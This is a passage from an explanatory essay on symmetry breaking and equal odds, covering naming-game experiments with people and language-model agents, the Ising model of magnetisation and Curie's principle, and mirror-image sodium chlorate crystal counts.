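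Helbing writes that in the long run both options have exactly the same chance. This requires the same bonus and the same rate of random switching for both, and enough time. A group of 40 that starts with 24 people on option 1 will probably settle with most people using it. The starting split stops mattering only much later, after rare runs of random switches have carried the group back and forth between the options.

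He offers the model as an explanation of why pedestrians in Europe prefer the right, why clock hands turn the way they do and why VHS beat the rival video system Betamax. Each of these happened once or spread by imitation from one place to another, so they can't test equal odds. The model shows that a lopsided result can come from equal options, but not that the options in these cases were equal. (If one option pays more, the long-run odds also change, as in the economist H. Peyton Young's theory.)

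### People naming a face

Experimenters can use the naming game to test for equal odds by starting many new groups. In the simplest version, a group of simulated agents has to agree on a name for an object. At each step two agents meet, and one says a name it knows, or invents one if it knows none. If the other agent knows the name, both forget all their other names. If not, it adds the name to its list. No agent sees the whole group, yet eventually they all use the same name. Since the rules treat all names alike, each name has the same chance of winning.

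Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, had people play the game online. Participants saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, trying to match a partner they couldn't talk to. A shared name emerged in groups where anyone could meet anyone, but not where each person met only the same few neighbours, either along a line or in a random network with four contacts each. Simulations of the naming game suggest that this is because neighbourhoods settle on different names, and each then has little reason to change.

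A second experiment, reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), tested how firmly such a convention holds. The researchers divided 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30. Players earned 10 cents when they gave the same name as their partner and lost 10 cents when they didn't. After each round, they saw only their partner's answer. Once a group had settled on a name, people working for the experimenters began to use the same alternative name every time, whatever their partners did.

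| Groups | Size of the committed minority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 21% or less | On average, 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end |
| Five | 25% to 31% | The new name won a majority, from 72% to 100% of the other players |

In one pair of groups, the minority failed in one and succeeded in the other, where it had one more person. This fits a simple model in which people use the name they have encountered most often in their last 12 or so meetings. With that memory length, the model's tipping point is a minority of about 24%.

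Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25% threshold to hold everywhere. In their model, a minority of a little over 10% can change the name if people remember only their last four meetings, but it takes about 40% if they remember 100. If the new name pays twice as much as the old one, less than 10% is enough. Participants in the experiment also had little attachment to a name they had learned minutes earlier. A mismatch cost them only ten cents, so a minority could keep using the new name until the others switched. If a minority of Swedes had tried this by driving on the right, they would have caused head-on collisions.

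Neither experiment with people shows that all candidate names were equally likely to win, and there is some evidence that they weren't. In their *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola and colleagues explain that they chose the minority's names from those that had commonly emerged as conventions in earlier studies, such as "Mary". If some names commonly won, the odds were not equal. When people can type any name they like, a familiar name probably has a head start, as focal points do. A fair test of equal odds would need a fixed list of names that people found equally familiar, and many more than ten groups.

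### Language models choosing a letter

Experiments with language models come closer to such a test, because researchers can fix the list and run the game many times. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) used groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. Both got 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt included the agent's last five rounds and an instruction to maximize its own score, but did not mention a group. The letters appeared in a new random order each time.

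With ten letters to choose from, every model's groups agreed on one, usually within 15 rounds of 24 meetings. They settled on some letters far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to Q and M, then compared the choices of agents that had no memory of earlier rounds to the outcomes of 40 separate games for each model.

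| Model | First choices that were M | Games that ended on M | Games that ended on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 14 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 4 |

None of the first choices differs significantly from an even split. With equal odds, all 40 games would end on the same letter about once in 550 billion tries, so the Llama 3 and 3.1 results rule out equal odds. The Llama 2 results also rule them out. The Claude result is weaker evidence against equal odds, because a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

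The bias also depends on the options. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 games, but they chose F over J in only 24 of 40. Two equally likely options would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time, so the groups may have had no bias between F and J.

### How unbiased agents make a biased group

Llama 3.1 agents show where the bias comes from. After one round, they follow a nearly symmetrical rule. An agent that matched its partner keeps its letter at least 99% of the time, and one that did not switches to its partner's letter at least 95% of the time. Averaged over the four possible first rounds, an agent picks M in the second round 48.7% of the time, which is not significantly different from half.

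The symmetry between Q and M breaks in the third round. An agent that played Q against M, then switched and played M against Q, has failed to match twice and now picks M with probability 55%. An agent with the mirror-image history, M against Q and then Q against M, picks M with probability 85%. If the two letters were interchangeable to the model, the second figure would be 45%. Averaged over the eight most common histories, the probability of picking M is 56%. From then on, agents meet M more often, match on it more often and keep it.

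Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, since isolated agents seem to have none. But the tests of isolated agents covered only their first choice, when their memory is empty. That is one of 1,365 states an agent can be in with two letters and a memory of five rounds. Each agent already has the bias in how it reacts to certain histories, and interactions in the group produce those histories. A researcher could find the bias in a single agent by giving it made-up histories and asking for its next choice.

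This makes a common precaution inadequate. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), a study of naming games on small networks, tested its letters for bias by collecting 2,000 choices from models with no memory. That kind of check would have found no bias in Q and M either.

Group size also affects which word becomes the convention. In a follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely each model was to choose each word in every memory state, then used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words, such as "tall" and "short". In a small group, early luck can decide the winner. As the group grows, one word wins more and more often, until it wins every time. The group size at which one word always won ranged from 2 agents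 to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

A small bias toward one option is more likely to decide the outcome in a larger group. If 24 agents each toss a fair coin, the share of heads typically misses 50% by roughly 10 percentage points, which can outweigh a bias of a few points. With 10,000 agents, it typically misses by about half a point, so a steady bias of a few points will nearly always prevail. If the options were exactly equivalent, the odds would stay at 50–50 however large the group.

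Interaction can reverse a preference. When the words were "straight" and "gay", single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the words were "her" and "his", groups settled on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two, although single agents of all four models were close to neutral.

Who meets whom can also affect which convention wins. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put the same simulated agents on networks with up to 100,000 members. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that reached agreement, the same word won most games on every type of network. The clearest exception was GPT-4o choosing between "she" and "he". When any agent could meet any other, "she" won 95% of games with 1,000 agents and all games in larger groups.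 When each agent had four fixed partners, "he" won 71% of games with 1,000 agents and all games with 100,000.

These follow-ups are not independent replications, because the teams overlap and the second reused the first one's probabilities. All the models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models may have different favourites or none.

In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, in groups of up to 150 agents with 10,000 possible words. In Helbing's model, more random switching always works against a convention. Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly, taking longer to agree at higher temperatures, but Phi-3 14B did the opposite. At the lowest temperature, Phi-3 agents often didn't settle on a word they already knew. They accumulated about 30 words each and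 still hadn't agreed after 175,000 meetings. At the highest temperature, they were down to about one word each within about 10,000 meetings. There were too few games per setting (10 to 15) and too many possible words to tell whether some words were favoured.

### Whether the models already know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the models create conventions. The models' training data probably includes research on coordination games, so they may just be repeating what players in such games do. Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules, ten times each, and asked questions about the game. Most recognised a coordination game and stated that the best move after a match is to play the same move again.

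Flint Ashery and his co-authors answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They found that the models took the game to have only two players. Two players can coordinate by repeating a successful choice. In a group, this can hinder agreement, because different pairs succeed with different letters and some agents have to switch. Agents that knew the game and always repeated a success would also not abandon an established letter, but groups of models did when enough agents held out for the other one. Overturning a group's agreement on M took 5 of 24 agents for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 21%, and 16 of 24 for Llama 2.

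Knowing the game could explain why the models come to agree, but not why they agree on M, because the research on coordination games doesn't favour one letter over another. Training could still cause the bias by leaving a model with slightly different reactions to the two letters. Flint Ashery and colleagues found a bias in a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions, so that training is not the only cause.

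If the same word wins every time, it is less clear that the result is a convention, because Lewis's fifth condition requires another pattern that people would keep to if the others did. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) applies a similar test to these experiments. It concludes that the winning name varies only weakly between games, and that the same agreement can count as a norm in a small group but not in a large one. In some of the cases that Flint and colleagues analysed, a large group would keep using the losing word if it started there, so that word would meet Lewis's condition even though no group starting afresh reaches it. In other cases the group would abandon the losing word. When Flint Ashery and colleagues started Llama 3.1 agents with only agreement on Q in their memories, the group soon switched to M, although both letters had the same payoff.

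## A magnet cooled below its critical temperature

Among the language models, a preference too weak to notice in one agent could settle the outcome for thousands. A magnet is a far larger group, with nearly 10²⁰ atoms in a cubic millimetre of iron. Each atom behaves like a tiny magnet that tends to line up with its neighbours. Above iron's critical temperature, about 770 °C, heat jostles the atoms so much that they point in all directions, and the iron as a whole has no magnetisation. Below it, neighbouring atoms line up and stay lined up even without an outside field. This is the standard example of spontaneous symmetry breaking.

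### The Gibbs distribution

Heat sometimes turns a spin in a direction that raises the energy. Under the Gibbs distribution, a state with energy E at temperature T has a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1.

The two-spin magnet that corresponds to Ana and Ben's game has energy −1/2 when the spins agree and +1/2 when they differ, so at temperature T each matching state is exp(1/T) times as likely as each mismatched one.

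| Temperature | Both up | Both down | They differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

At high temperatures the pair behaves almost as it would under equal mixing, and at low temperatures almost as it would under equal-odds selection.

### How two magnetised states appear

Listing all the states of 10²⁰ spins is impossible, so physicists often start with the mean-field version of the Ising model, in which every spin couples weakly to all the others. The magnetisation m is the average of all the spins and runs from −1 to +1. The total field on each spin is H = Jm + h, where J is its combined coupling to the other spins and h is the external field.

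A spin in a field H has energy −H if it points up and +H if it points down. Its average under the Gibbs distribution is

[exp(H/T) − exp(−H/T)] / [exp(H/T) + exp(−H/T)] = tanh(H/T)

Since all the spins are alike, this average has to equal m, the value it started from:

m = tanh((Jm + h)/T)

With no outside field, m = 0 always solves the equation. For small m, the right-hand side is close to (J/T)m. If T is above J, this is smaller than m, so any chance majority shrinks away. If T is below J, it is larger than m, so a small majority grows until it reaches one of two new solutions, which are equal in size and opposite in sign. The critical temperature in this model is therefore J.

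| T/J | Magnetisation | Share of spins in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0 | 50% |
| 0.99 | ±0.17 | 59% |
| 0.9 | ±0.53 | 76% |
| 0.8 | ±0.71 | 86% |
| 0.5 | ±0.96 | 98% |

Wannier's *Statistical Physics* plots this curve together with measurements for iron, nickel, cobalt and magnetite. But the mean-field model is only an approximation. A line of spins that couple only to their nearest neighbours has no critical temperature, and square and cubic lattices have lower critical temperatures than the mean-field equation predicts.

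### Zero on average

With no outside field, flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged. The Gibbs distribution therefore gives each state and its flipped counterpart the same probability, so the average magnetisation is exactly zero for any number of spins at any temperature. Yet a magnet below its critical temperature stays magnetised in one direction.

Wallace (2018), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Finite Quantum Systems*, explains why the two facts are compatible in a classical magnet, which can be described without quantum mechanics. Below the critical temperature, the distribution is very nearly an equal mixture of two distributions, one for magnets that point up and one for magnets that point down. A single spin has a 0.5 chance of being up whether the magnet is hot or cold. But in a cold magnet, one spin's direction is good evidence of the direction of the others, and of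 its own direction tomorrow. Someone who checked only one spin once in each magnet couldn't tell hot magnets from cold ones, just as an observer who watches only Ana can't tell equal mixing from equal-odds selection.

A magnet rarely crosses from one half to the other because it would have to pass through an even split, which is very unlikely. In the mean-field model at T = 0.8J, the even split is less likely than either magnetised state by a factor of roughly exp(0.036N), where N is the number of spins. If each spin has 10¹² chances a second to turn, the typical time between reversals is very roughly as follows:

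| Spins | Time between reversals |
|---|---|
| 100 | Under a billionth of a second |
| 1,000 | A day |
| 2,000 | Trillions of years |

When spins couple only to their neighbours, the reversal can spread from one side of the magnet to the other. The expected time before a reversal then grows exponentially with the area of the boundary between up and down spins instead of the volume, but that boundary still contains a huge number of spins in any visible magnet. Wallace crudely estimates that quantum tunnelling, which could reverse a cubic millimetre of solid even without heat, would take about exp(10²²) seconds to do so.

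The zero average therefore describes a large collection of magnets, or one magnet over a time too long for anyone to observe. We can't tell from it how a particular magnet came to point up, or whether its chance of doing so was one half when it cooled.

### A weak field and many spins

Suppose that a weak outside field h favours up. It lowers the energy of the up state by Nhm and raises the energy of the down state by the same amount, so the gap between them is 2Nhm. The Gibbs distribution then gives

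P(up) / P(down) = exp(2Nhm/T)

Equal odds are easily upset because the number of spins appears in the exponent. At T = 0.8J, a spin with no neighbours would point up about 50.007% of the time in a field so weak that hm/T = 0.0001.

| Spins | Ratio of up to down | Magnets that point up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 100,000 | 5 × 10⁸ | All but about 1 in 500 million |
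| 1,000,000 | exp(200), or about 7 × 10⁸⁶ | All |

To keep the odds within a percentage point of even, the field has to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of spins. For a million spins, hm/T would have to be below about 0.00000002.

These odds hold only in equilibrium, after the magnet has reversed often enough for the field to have its full effect. Given the reversal times, a magnet of 10,000 spins at T = 0.8J would never reach equilibrium.

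### The order of the limits

The bias formula also explains the usual mathematical definition of spontaneous symmetry breaking. Averaging over the two states, with the odds above, gives a magnetisation of

m tanh(Nhm/T)

Physicists want to know what is left when the field disappears and the magnet is very large. The answer depends on which of the two they arrange first:

- If the field shrinks to zero while N stays fixed, the average falls to zero. This is the puzzle again.
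- If N grows without limit while the field stays fixed, the tanh goes to 1 and the average becomes m. Shrinking the field to zero afterwards leaves the magnet fully magnetised.

Borsboom and Dupont (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking through Superselection by Boundary Conditions*, write out the same pair of limits for a quantum magnet and note that physicists often treat the mismatch as the signature of spontaneous symmetry breaking. Friedli and Velenik's textbook *Statistical Mechanics of Lattice Systems* (2017) explains that the remaining magnetisation is +m if the field approaches zero from the positive side and −m if it approaches from the negative side. An experimenter can use this to prepare a magnet that points in any chosen direction.

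In this account the field determines the direction with certainty. The account includes no odds, so the order of the limits can't be a reason to think the odds are equal.

### Whether an infinite magnet explains a finite one

Every real magnet is finite, and physicists and philosophers disagree about what the model of an infinite magnet shows about real ones. *Effects of symmetry breaking in finite quantum systems* (2013) takes the strict view that this kind of symmetry breaking can't happen in a finite system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* agrees for quantum systems, but also mentions Fraser's argument that the infinite limit isn't needed.

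Symmetry breaking is harder to explain in a quantum magnet than in a classical one. A classical magnet with no field has two states of lowest energy, up and down. A finite quantum magnet usually has only one, a symmetric superposition of up and down with no net magnetisation. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems* (2013) notes that finite samples in nature break the symmetry, but that the theory seems able to reproduce this only for infinite ones.

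The usual reply is that the symmetric state becomes extremely easy to disturb as the magnet grows. Borsboom and Dupont's example is a line of N spins in a sideways field of strength B. The gap between its lowest energy and the next is about (1 − B²)Bᴺ, in units of the coupling. With B = 0.5 and only 100 spins, the gap is about 6 × 10⁻³¹, and an outside disturbance of about that size is enough to leave the magnet pointing one way.

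*Criteria for the absence of quantum fluctuations after spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2014) adds that real systems behave like infinite ones, for all practical purposes, from somewhere between 100 and 10,000 particles. The mean-field reversal times fit that range, rising from a day to trillions of years between 1,000 and 2,000 spins. The infinite limit seems to be simply a good approximation here, since a magnet that would take trillions of years to reverse can't reverse in practice. The limit is much less useful for explaining why a magnet points up and not down.

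### What picks the direction

Borsboom and Dupont argue that something outside the magnet always determines the direction in which it magnetizes. No magnet is perfectly isolated, and even a stray oxygen molecule, which is slightly magnetic, can have this effect. They propose reading "spontaneous" in "spontaneous symmetry breaking" as "subtle". The classical Ising model gives a precise version of the same idea. If the spins around the edge of a cold magnet point up, the interior settles into the up state, however far away the edge is.

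Wallace accepts the mathematics but doubts that an outside field picks the direction in iron. Cooled iron usually forms domains, typically 10,000 to a million atoms across. The atoms within each domain point the same way, but the direction differs between domains. A uniform stray field would line up all the atoms. A stray field that varied from place to place could produce domains, but only if it varied on the same scale as they do. Physicists already explain the size of the domains without a stray field, by weighing the energy needed to form a wall between domains against the magnetic forces between the domains.

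Estimates from the bias formula support Wallace here. Near iron's critical temperature, h/T is roughly 7 in 100 million in the Earth's magnetic field. If m is about 0.5, a block of some 30 million atoms, about 300 along each edge, would be seven times as likely to point with the field as against it. Even a small domain contains around 10¹² atoms, so in equilibrium practically every domain would point with the Earth's field. Real domains don't, because the magnetic forces between them, which the Ising model leaves out, have a much larger effect than the Earth's weak field.

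Tiny grains of magnetite in lava fit the formula better, since each is small enough to be a single domain. While the lava is hot, the grains' magnetization keeps reversing, and the Earth's field makes one direction slightly more common. As the lava cools, reversals become so rare that the slight majority remains. Geologists use this majority to work out which way the Earth's field pointed when the rock formed.

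A magnet that cools suddenly has no time to reverse back and forth, so random fluctuations may decide the direction of its magnetisation. Suppose that the spins of a mean-field magnet start at a very high temperature, where each is equally likely to point either way, and that the temperature then drops at once to 0.8J. Any small majority then grows. Chance contributes to it through the spins' starting directions and their random turns afterwards. If each spin gets its chances to turn at the same average rate, these two contributions together are equivalent to an initial magnetisation of about √(5/N) in one direction or the other for N spins. The field is equivalent to a fixed initial magnetisation of h/(J − T). With the same field as before, that is 0.00056, compared with about 0.022 from chance for 10,000 spins and 0.0022 for a million.

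| Spins | Chance of up in equilibrium | Chance of up after sudden cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 100% | 60% |
| 100,000,000 | Practically 100% | 99% |

The magnet and the field are the same in both columns; only the history differs. In equilibrium, the field's advantage grows with the number of spins. After sudden cooling, it grows with the square root of that number, because the field only has to outweigh the chance majority at the start. So the odds depend on how the magnet reached its state as well as on its energy, just as the two hunters' odds changed with the rule for who moves first.

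### Curie's principle

In 1894 the French physicist Pierre Curie proposed a rule that seems to forbid all this. If an effect is lopsided, he wrote, "this asymmetry must be found in the causes which gave rise to them". Ismael (1997), in *Curie's Principle*, shows that the rule follows from determinism:

1. Suppose the laws allow each cause only one effect, and treat up and down alike.
2. Swap up and down throughout. If the cause was symmetric, it is still the same cause.
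3. It must therefore have the same effect as before. But the swap has also turned the effect over, so the effect must be symmetric too.

The mean-field equation is consistent with the principle. Without an outside field, nothing in the equation moves a magnet with m exactly 0 away from that value. Similarly, nothing makes a perfectly straight rod under a perfectly central load buckle to one side rather than another.

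One way to reconcile Curie's principle with a magnet that points in a single direction is to suppose that the cause was never quite symmetric. Below the critical temperature the even split is unstable, so an imbalance too small to see, in the surroundings or in the positions of the spins, can grow into a visible one. Norton therefore argues in *Curie's Truism* that whether the principle holds depends on what one decides to label the cause. It fails if the cause is only the drop in temperature, which is symmetric, but holds if the cause includes the position of every spin.

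The other answer applies when the outcome involves real chance, or when the description leaves out the details that decide it. Ismael points out that the effect of a chancy law is a set of probabilities, and that the principle then applies to those probabilities. If the cause is symmetric, up and down must be equally likely. Each magnet still ends up magnetised in one direction, so the symmetry survives only in the odds over many runs. Harsanyi and Selten's requirement that a solution ignore the names of the options works similarly, but it gives equal odds to each player separately. A magnet's spins are coupled, so its equal odds apply to whole magnetised states.

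This version of the principle can also be used in reverse, to infer an asymmetry from an uneven count of outcomes. In 1956, the physicist Chien-Shiung Wu of Columbia University and colleagues at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington found that cobalt-60 atoms decaying in a magnetic field emit more electrons on one side than on the other. A single decay could not have shown that left–right symmetry was violated, but the uneven count over many decays did, because a symmetric law would have produced an even one. Similarly, an uneven count over many cooled magnets would show that something in the magnets or their surroundings favoured a direction.

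Stewart and Golubitsky use the name "Extended Curie's principle" for a weaker version of the principle, in which the symmetry survives in the whole set of solutions (Brading, Castellani and Teh 2023, *Notes to Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking*). For the magnet, the set contains up and down, and swapping the two leaves it unchanged. But a symmetric set of possible outcomes doesn't imply symmetric odds, because the set would be the same if up happened 99 times out of 100.

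### Odds that follow from theory and odds that physicists assume

If a magnet's energy is exactly symmetric between up and down and the magnet follows the Gibbs distribution, each direction has a probability of one half. The same is true of a magnet that cools too fast to reach equilibrium, as long as its starting conditions and the random jostling are also symmetric. Wallace states the condition on the starting point explicitly when he gives each state a 50% chance. Both proofs assume symmetry, so neither can show that a given magnet's surroundings are symmetric, and the bias formula shows that even a small asymmetry can make the odds unequal.

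The theory of infinite magnets, which gives spontaneous symmetry breaking its exact meaning, does not determine the odds of up versus down. Below the critical temperature, an infinite Ising magnet with no external field has an up state and a down state, and any mixture of the two also meets the mathematical definition of equilibrium. A mixture with odds of 90 to 10 qualifies as well as one with even odds.

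Many introductions don't separate the claim that a magnet settles into positive or negative magnetisation from the claim that the two are equally likely. National Tsing Hua University's lecture page *Ising models and spontaneous symmetry breaking* explains that the model "will choose between" them, which is true whatever the odds are. For a magnet in a laboratory, whether the odds are equal depends on the field, the edges and the speed of cooling. Experimenters can check by cooling the magnet many times and counting the outcomes, as they have done with crystals and with cold atoms. Reversing whatever weak field remains is a useful further check, because if the more common direction reverses with the field, the imbalance can't be due to chance in the spins alone.

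## Left- and right-handed crystals of sodium chlorate

Since 1898, chemists have been counting outcomes of this kind in sodium chlorate, a salt that dissolves in water and crystallises again as the water evaporates. Its crystals come in two mirror-image forms, and a laboratory can grow hundreds of batches and count how many of each form appear.

### Handed crystals from parts with no hand

An object is chiral, or handed, if it cannot be turned to coincide with its mirror image. A screw is chiral, for example. In water, sodium chlorate separates into sodium ions and chlorate ions, neither of which is chiral. A chlorate ion is a low pyramid with a chlorine atom at the top and three oxygen atoms at the base, and its mirror image is the same pyramid turned round. But the ions pack into a crystal in a twisted pattern that can wind either way, just as plain bricks can form a left- or right-handed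 spiral staircase.

A crystal and its mirror image have the same distances between atoms, and the electromagnetic forces that hold them together are the same in both. The two forms therefore have the same energy, apart from a minute difference due to the weak nuclear force, which does distinguish left from right. They also have the same melting point and solubility, as Niinomi explains in *Emergence and Control of Crystal Chirality via Achiral Precursor*. The forms differ in their effect on polarised light, whose waves vibrate in a single plane. A right-handed crystal turns this plane clockwise and a left-handed one anticlockwise, so an experimenter can sort the crystals with two polarising filters.

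### Counting crystals in still water

Kipping and Pope, in *Enantiomorphism*, let 46 dishes of solution evaporate undisturbed and tested the crystals under a microscope. To avoid bias, they discarded no crystal after determining its hand and did no calculations until they finished counting. They found 1,571 right-handed crystals and 1,566 left-handed ones, so 50.08% were right-handed.

They gave the error on this percentage as 0.11 points, which is far too small because they divided the spread between dishes by the square root of the number of crystals instead of the number of dishes. *Crystallization of Sodium Chlorate with d-Glucose Co-Solute Is Not Enantioselective* (Alexander, 2008) gives 1.4 points for the same data. A true share of 48% or 52% would therefore fit Kipping and Pope's counts quite well.

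One dish had 24% right-handed crystals and another had 77%. If each crystal were equally likely to be left- or right-handed, independently of the others, a dish of average size (68 crystals) would typically be within about 6 percentage points of an even split, but the typical gap was over 9. Crystals in the same dish are therefore not quite independent, perhaps because fragments of one crystal sometimes start others.

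In *Nucleation and Chiral Symmetry Breaking Under Controlled Hydrodynamic Flows*, Wu, Martin and Tharrington counted 2,523 right-handed and 2,872 left-handed crystals from about 100 still crystallisations. They describe this as a bias towards right-handed crystals, but 53.2% of the crystals they counted were left-handed. If the crystals were like 5,395 independent coin tosses, this result would be 4.75 standard deviations from an even split, which happens about once in 500,000 tries. If the crystals clumped as much as in Kipping and Pope's dishes, it would be only about 3 standard deviations, or once in 400 tries. Something probably did favour left-handed crystals in Wu, Martin and Tharrington's experiments, though possible clumping weakens the evidence.

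### Stirring

In the late 1980s, the chemist Dilip Kondepudi was looking for a simple system that would break the symmetry between left and right. According to Physics Today's *Crushing a Solution of Left-Handed and Right-Handed Crystals Breaks Its Chiral Symmetry* (2005), he saw a crystal fall to the bottom of a flask and stirred the solution on a whim. All the crystals that formed afterward had the same hand as the first. In 1990, Kondepudi, Rebecca Kaufman and Nolini Singh reported that 99.7% of the crystals in a stirred sample had the same hand, which was left in some samples and right in others.

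Wu and colleagues repeated this at several stirring speeds. The table shows results for 19 samples at each of two speeds. A sample counts as one-handed if more than 95% of its crystals had the same handedness.

| Turns per second | Right-handed samples | Left-handed samples | Mixed samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 0 |

At one turn per second, every sample came out either left-handed or right-handed. A still dish is like equal mixing, because each crystal's handedness is set more or less independently. A well-stirred dish is like equal-odds selection, provided that the odds are equal. The split of 12 left to 7 right doesn't settle whether they are. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 36% of the time, but the counts also fit a chance of going left anywhere from about 38% to 84%.

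Each crystal in a still dish counts as a separate result, but a stirred dish gives only one result however many crystals it holds. If stirred dishes came out left-handed as often as the individual crystals in Wu and colleagues' still dishes, 53.2% of the time, it would typically take more than 900 stirred dishes for the excess to reach two standard deviations. Being fairly sure of detecting it would take about twice as many.

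### How one crystal takes over

The usual explanation is that a single early crystal settles the result:

1. The evaporating solution comes to hold more salt than it can keep dissolved. It may stay clear for hours, because a new crystal has to get over an energy barrier before it can grow.
2. Eventually one crystal forms. It is left- or right-handed with equal odds if nothing else intervenes.
3. Stirring breaks tiny fragments off it. Each fragment has the same hand and grows into a crystal of its own.
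4. The copies take salt out of the solution, which makes it much less likely that a rival crystal will form.

Step 4 works because the rate at which new crystals form is extremely sensitive to concentration. The rate is proportional to exp[−A/ln²(c/c₀)], where c is the concentration, c₀ is the concentration at saturation and A depends on temperature. Wu and colleagues put the energy barrier at about 100 times the typical thermal energy, which makes the exponent about −100. If that is the exponent when the solution is 20% above saturation, then at 19% it is about −110, and new crystals form some 19,000 times more slowly. The copies therefore need to deplete the solution only slightly to keep competing crystals from forming.

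Wu and colleagues thought that the flow of the liquid was the main cause of the one-handed samples, because it mixed the depleted solution through the dish. They had noticed, however, that a heavy stirring bar crushed small crystals and produced one-handed samples by itself, so they switched to a floating bar. A later paper, *Chiral symmetry breaking in crystal growth*, attributes the whole effect to such damage and concludes that the flow may have little to do with it.

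Stirring doesn't always produce crystals of a single hand. If the solution cools fast, so many crystals form at once that the first can't take over. *Chiral symmetry breaking due to impeller size in cooling crystallization* reports that under such conditions a stirrer with a large surface gave an even mixture, while the smallest stirrer, turning at the same speed, gave nearly 100% of one hand.

### Grinding an even mixture

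The single-crystal explanation can't explain an experiment that starts with over a million crystals, half of each hand. In *Total Chiral Symmetry Breaking during Crystallization*, Viedma put 6 grams of left-handed and 6 grams of right-handed crystals into a flask with too little water to dissolve them all, then stirred them with small glass balls. After 24 hours, all the crystals had the same hand, left or right at random. When he started with 6.3 grams of one form and 5.7 grams of the other, all the crystals ended up in the more plentiful form every time, after only 8 hours. Without the balls, the mixture stayed as it was for days.

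Chemists now call this process Viedma ripening. The balls keep grinding fragments off the crystals. Small fragments dissolve more easily than large crystals, and once a fragment has dissolved completely, its ions are neither left- nor right-handed and can join a crystal of either form. This lets one form turn into the other, but it doesn't by itself favour the more common form, because dissolved salt would go to the two forms in proportion to how much of each there was.

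The majority gains if some fragments rejoin a crystal before they dissolve. A fragment fits only crystals of its own hand and is more likely to meet one if they are common. Suppose fragments dissolve at a rate of 1 and rejoin at a rate equal to their form's share of the crystals. With a 60:40 mixture, the majority recovers 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%, of its fragments and the minority only 0.4/1.4, or 28.6%. The majority therefore loses proportionately less salt to the common pool and takes out 60% of the salt there, so its share grows until the other form is gone.

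Crystal size can matter as well as each form's starting share. According to *Isothermal Deracemization of Sodium Chlorate in an Agitated Reactor*, the form with the larger crystals won whatever the starting proportions, because small crystals dissolved and large ones grew from the dissolved material. Viedma also noticed that small differences in crystal quality could decide which form won.

### Seeds and impurities

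An experimenter can get crystals of a particular hand by adding a seed crystal of that hand. Kipping and Pope found that when a supersaturated solution contained a single seed crystal, all the crystals that formed afterward had the same hand as the seed. Callahan and Ni (2014), in *An investigation into the effect of mixing on the secondary nucleation*, got the same result every time in a stirred tank, as long as nothing scraped its wall.

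A seed crystal can determine the hand of another crystal without any liquid. In *Spontaneous chiral symmetry breaking in a single crystal*, Oketani, Okada and colleagues (2025) heated crystals of an organic compound that contained equal numbers of left- and right-handed molecules. At about 150 to 180 °C, each crystal rearranged itself within seconds to tens of seconds, and half of its molecules switched hand, leaving molecules of one hand only. In 20 trials, a one-handed seed crystal touched the one being heated. The new crystal took the seed's hand with over 95% probability if the change began at the point of contact, and a random hand if it began anywhere else.

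Unnoticed seed crystals can bias any count. Kipping and Pope also dissolved ordinary glucose, which is chiral, in the sodium chlorate solution, and 68% of the crystals were left-handed. All 25 dishes had a left-handed majority, which 25 fair coins would produce about once in 33 million tries. Chemists accepted for a century that glucose was responsible. Alexander repeated the experiment with fresh materials in 86 dishes and counted 624 right-handed crystals and 614 left-handed ones. He suspects that tiny seeds survived in the original solution, because Kipping and Pope had redissolved the crystals from each batch in as little hot water as possible and used them again. The 25 dishes would then not have been separate trials, and their left-handed majorities would not be evidence that glucose had an effect.

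Viedma ran into a similar puzzle when he changed how he prepared the mixture. In *Selective Chiral Symmetry Breaking during Crystallization*, he let both forms grow together in each dish, with a fan blowing over it for at least a day, then ground them. He did this in six runs over almost two years.

| Run | Solutions | Ended with L crystals | Ended with D crystals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
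| 2 | 240 | 236 | 4 |
| 3 | 200 | 102 | 98 |
| 4 | 100 | 83 | 17 |
| 5 | 100 | 49 | 51 |
| 6 | 100 | 73 | 27 |

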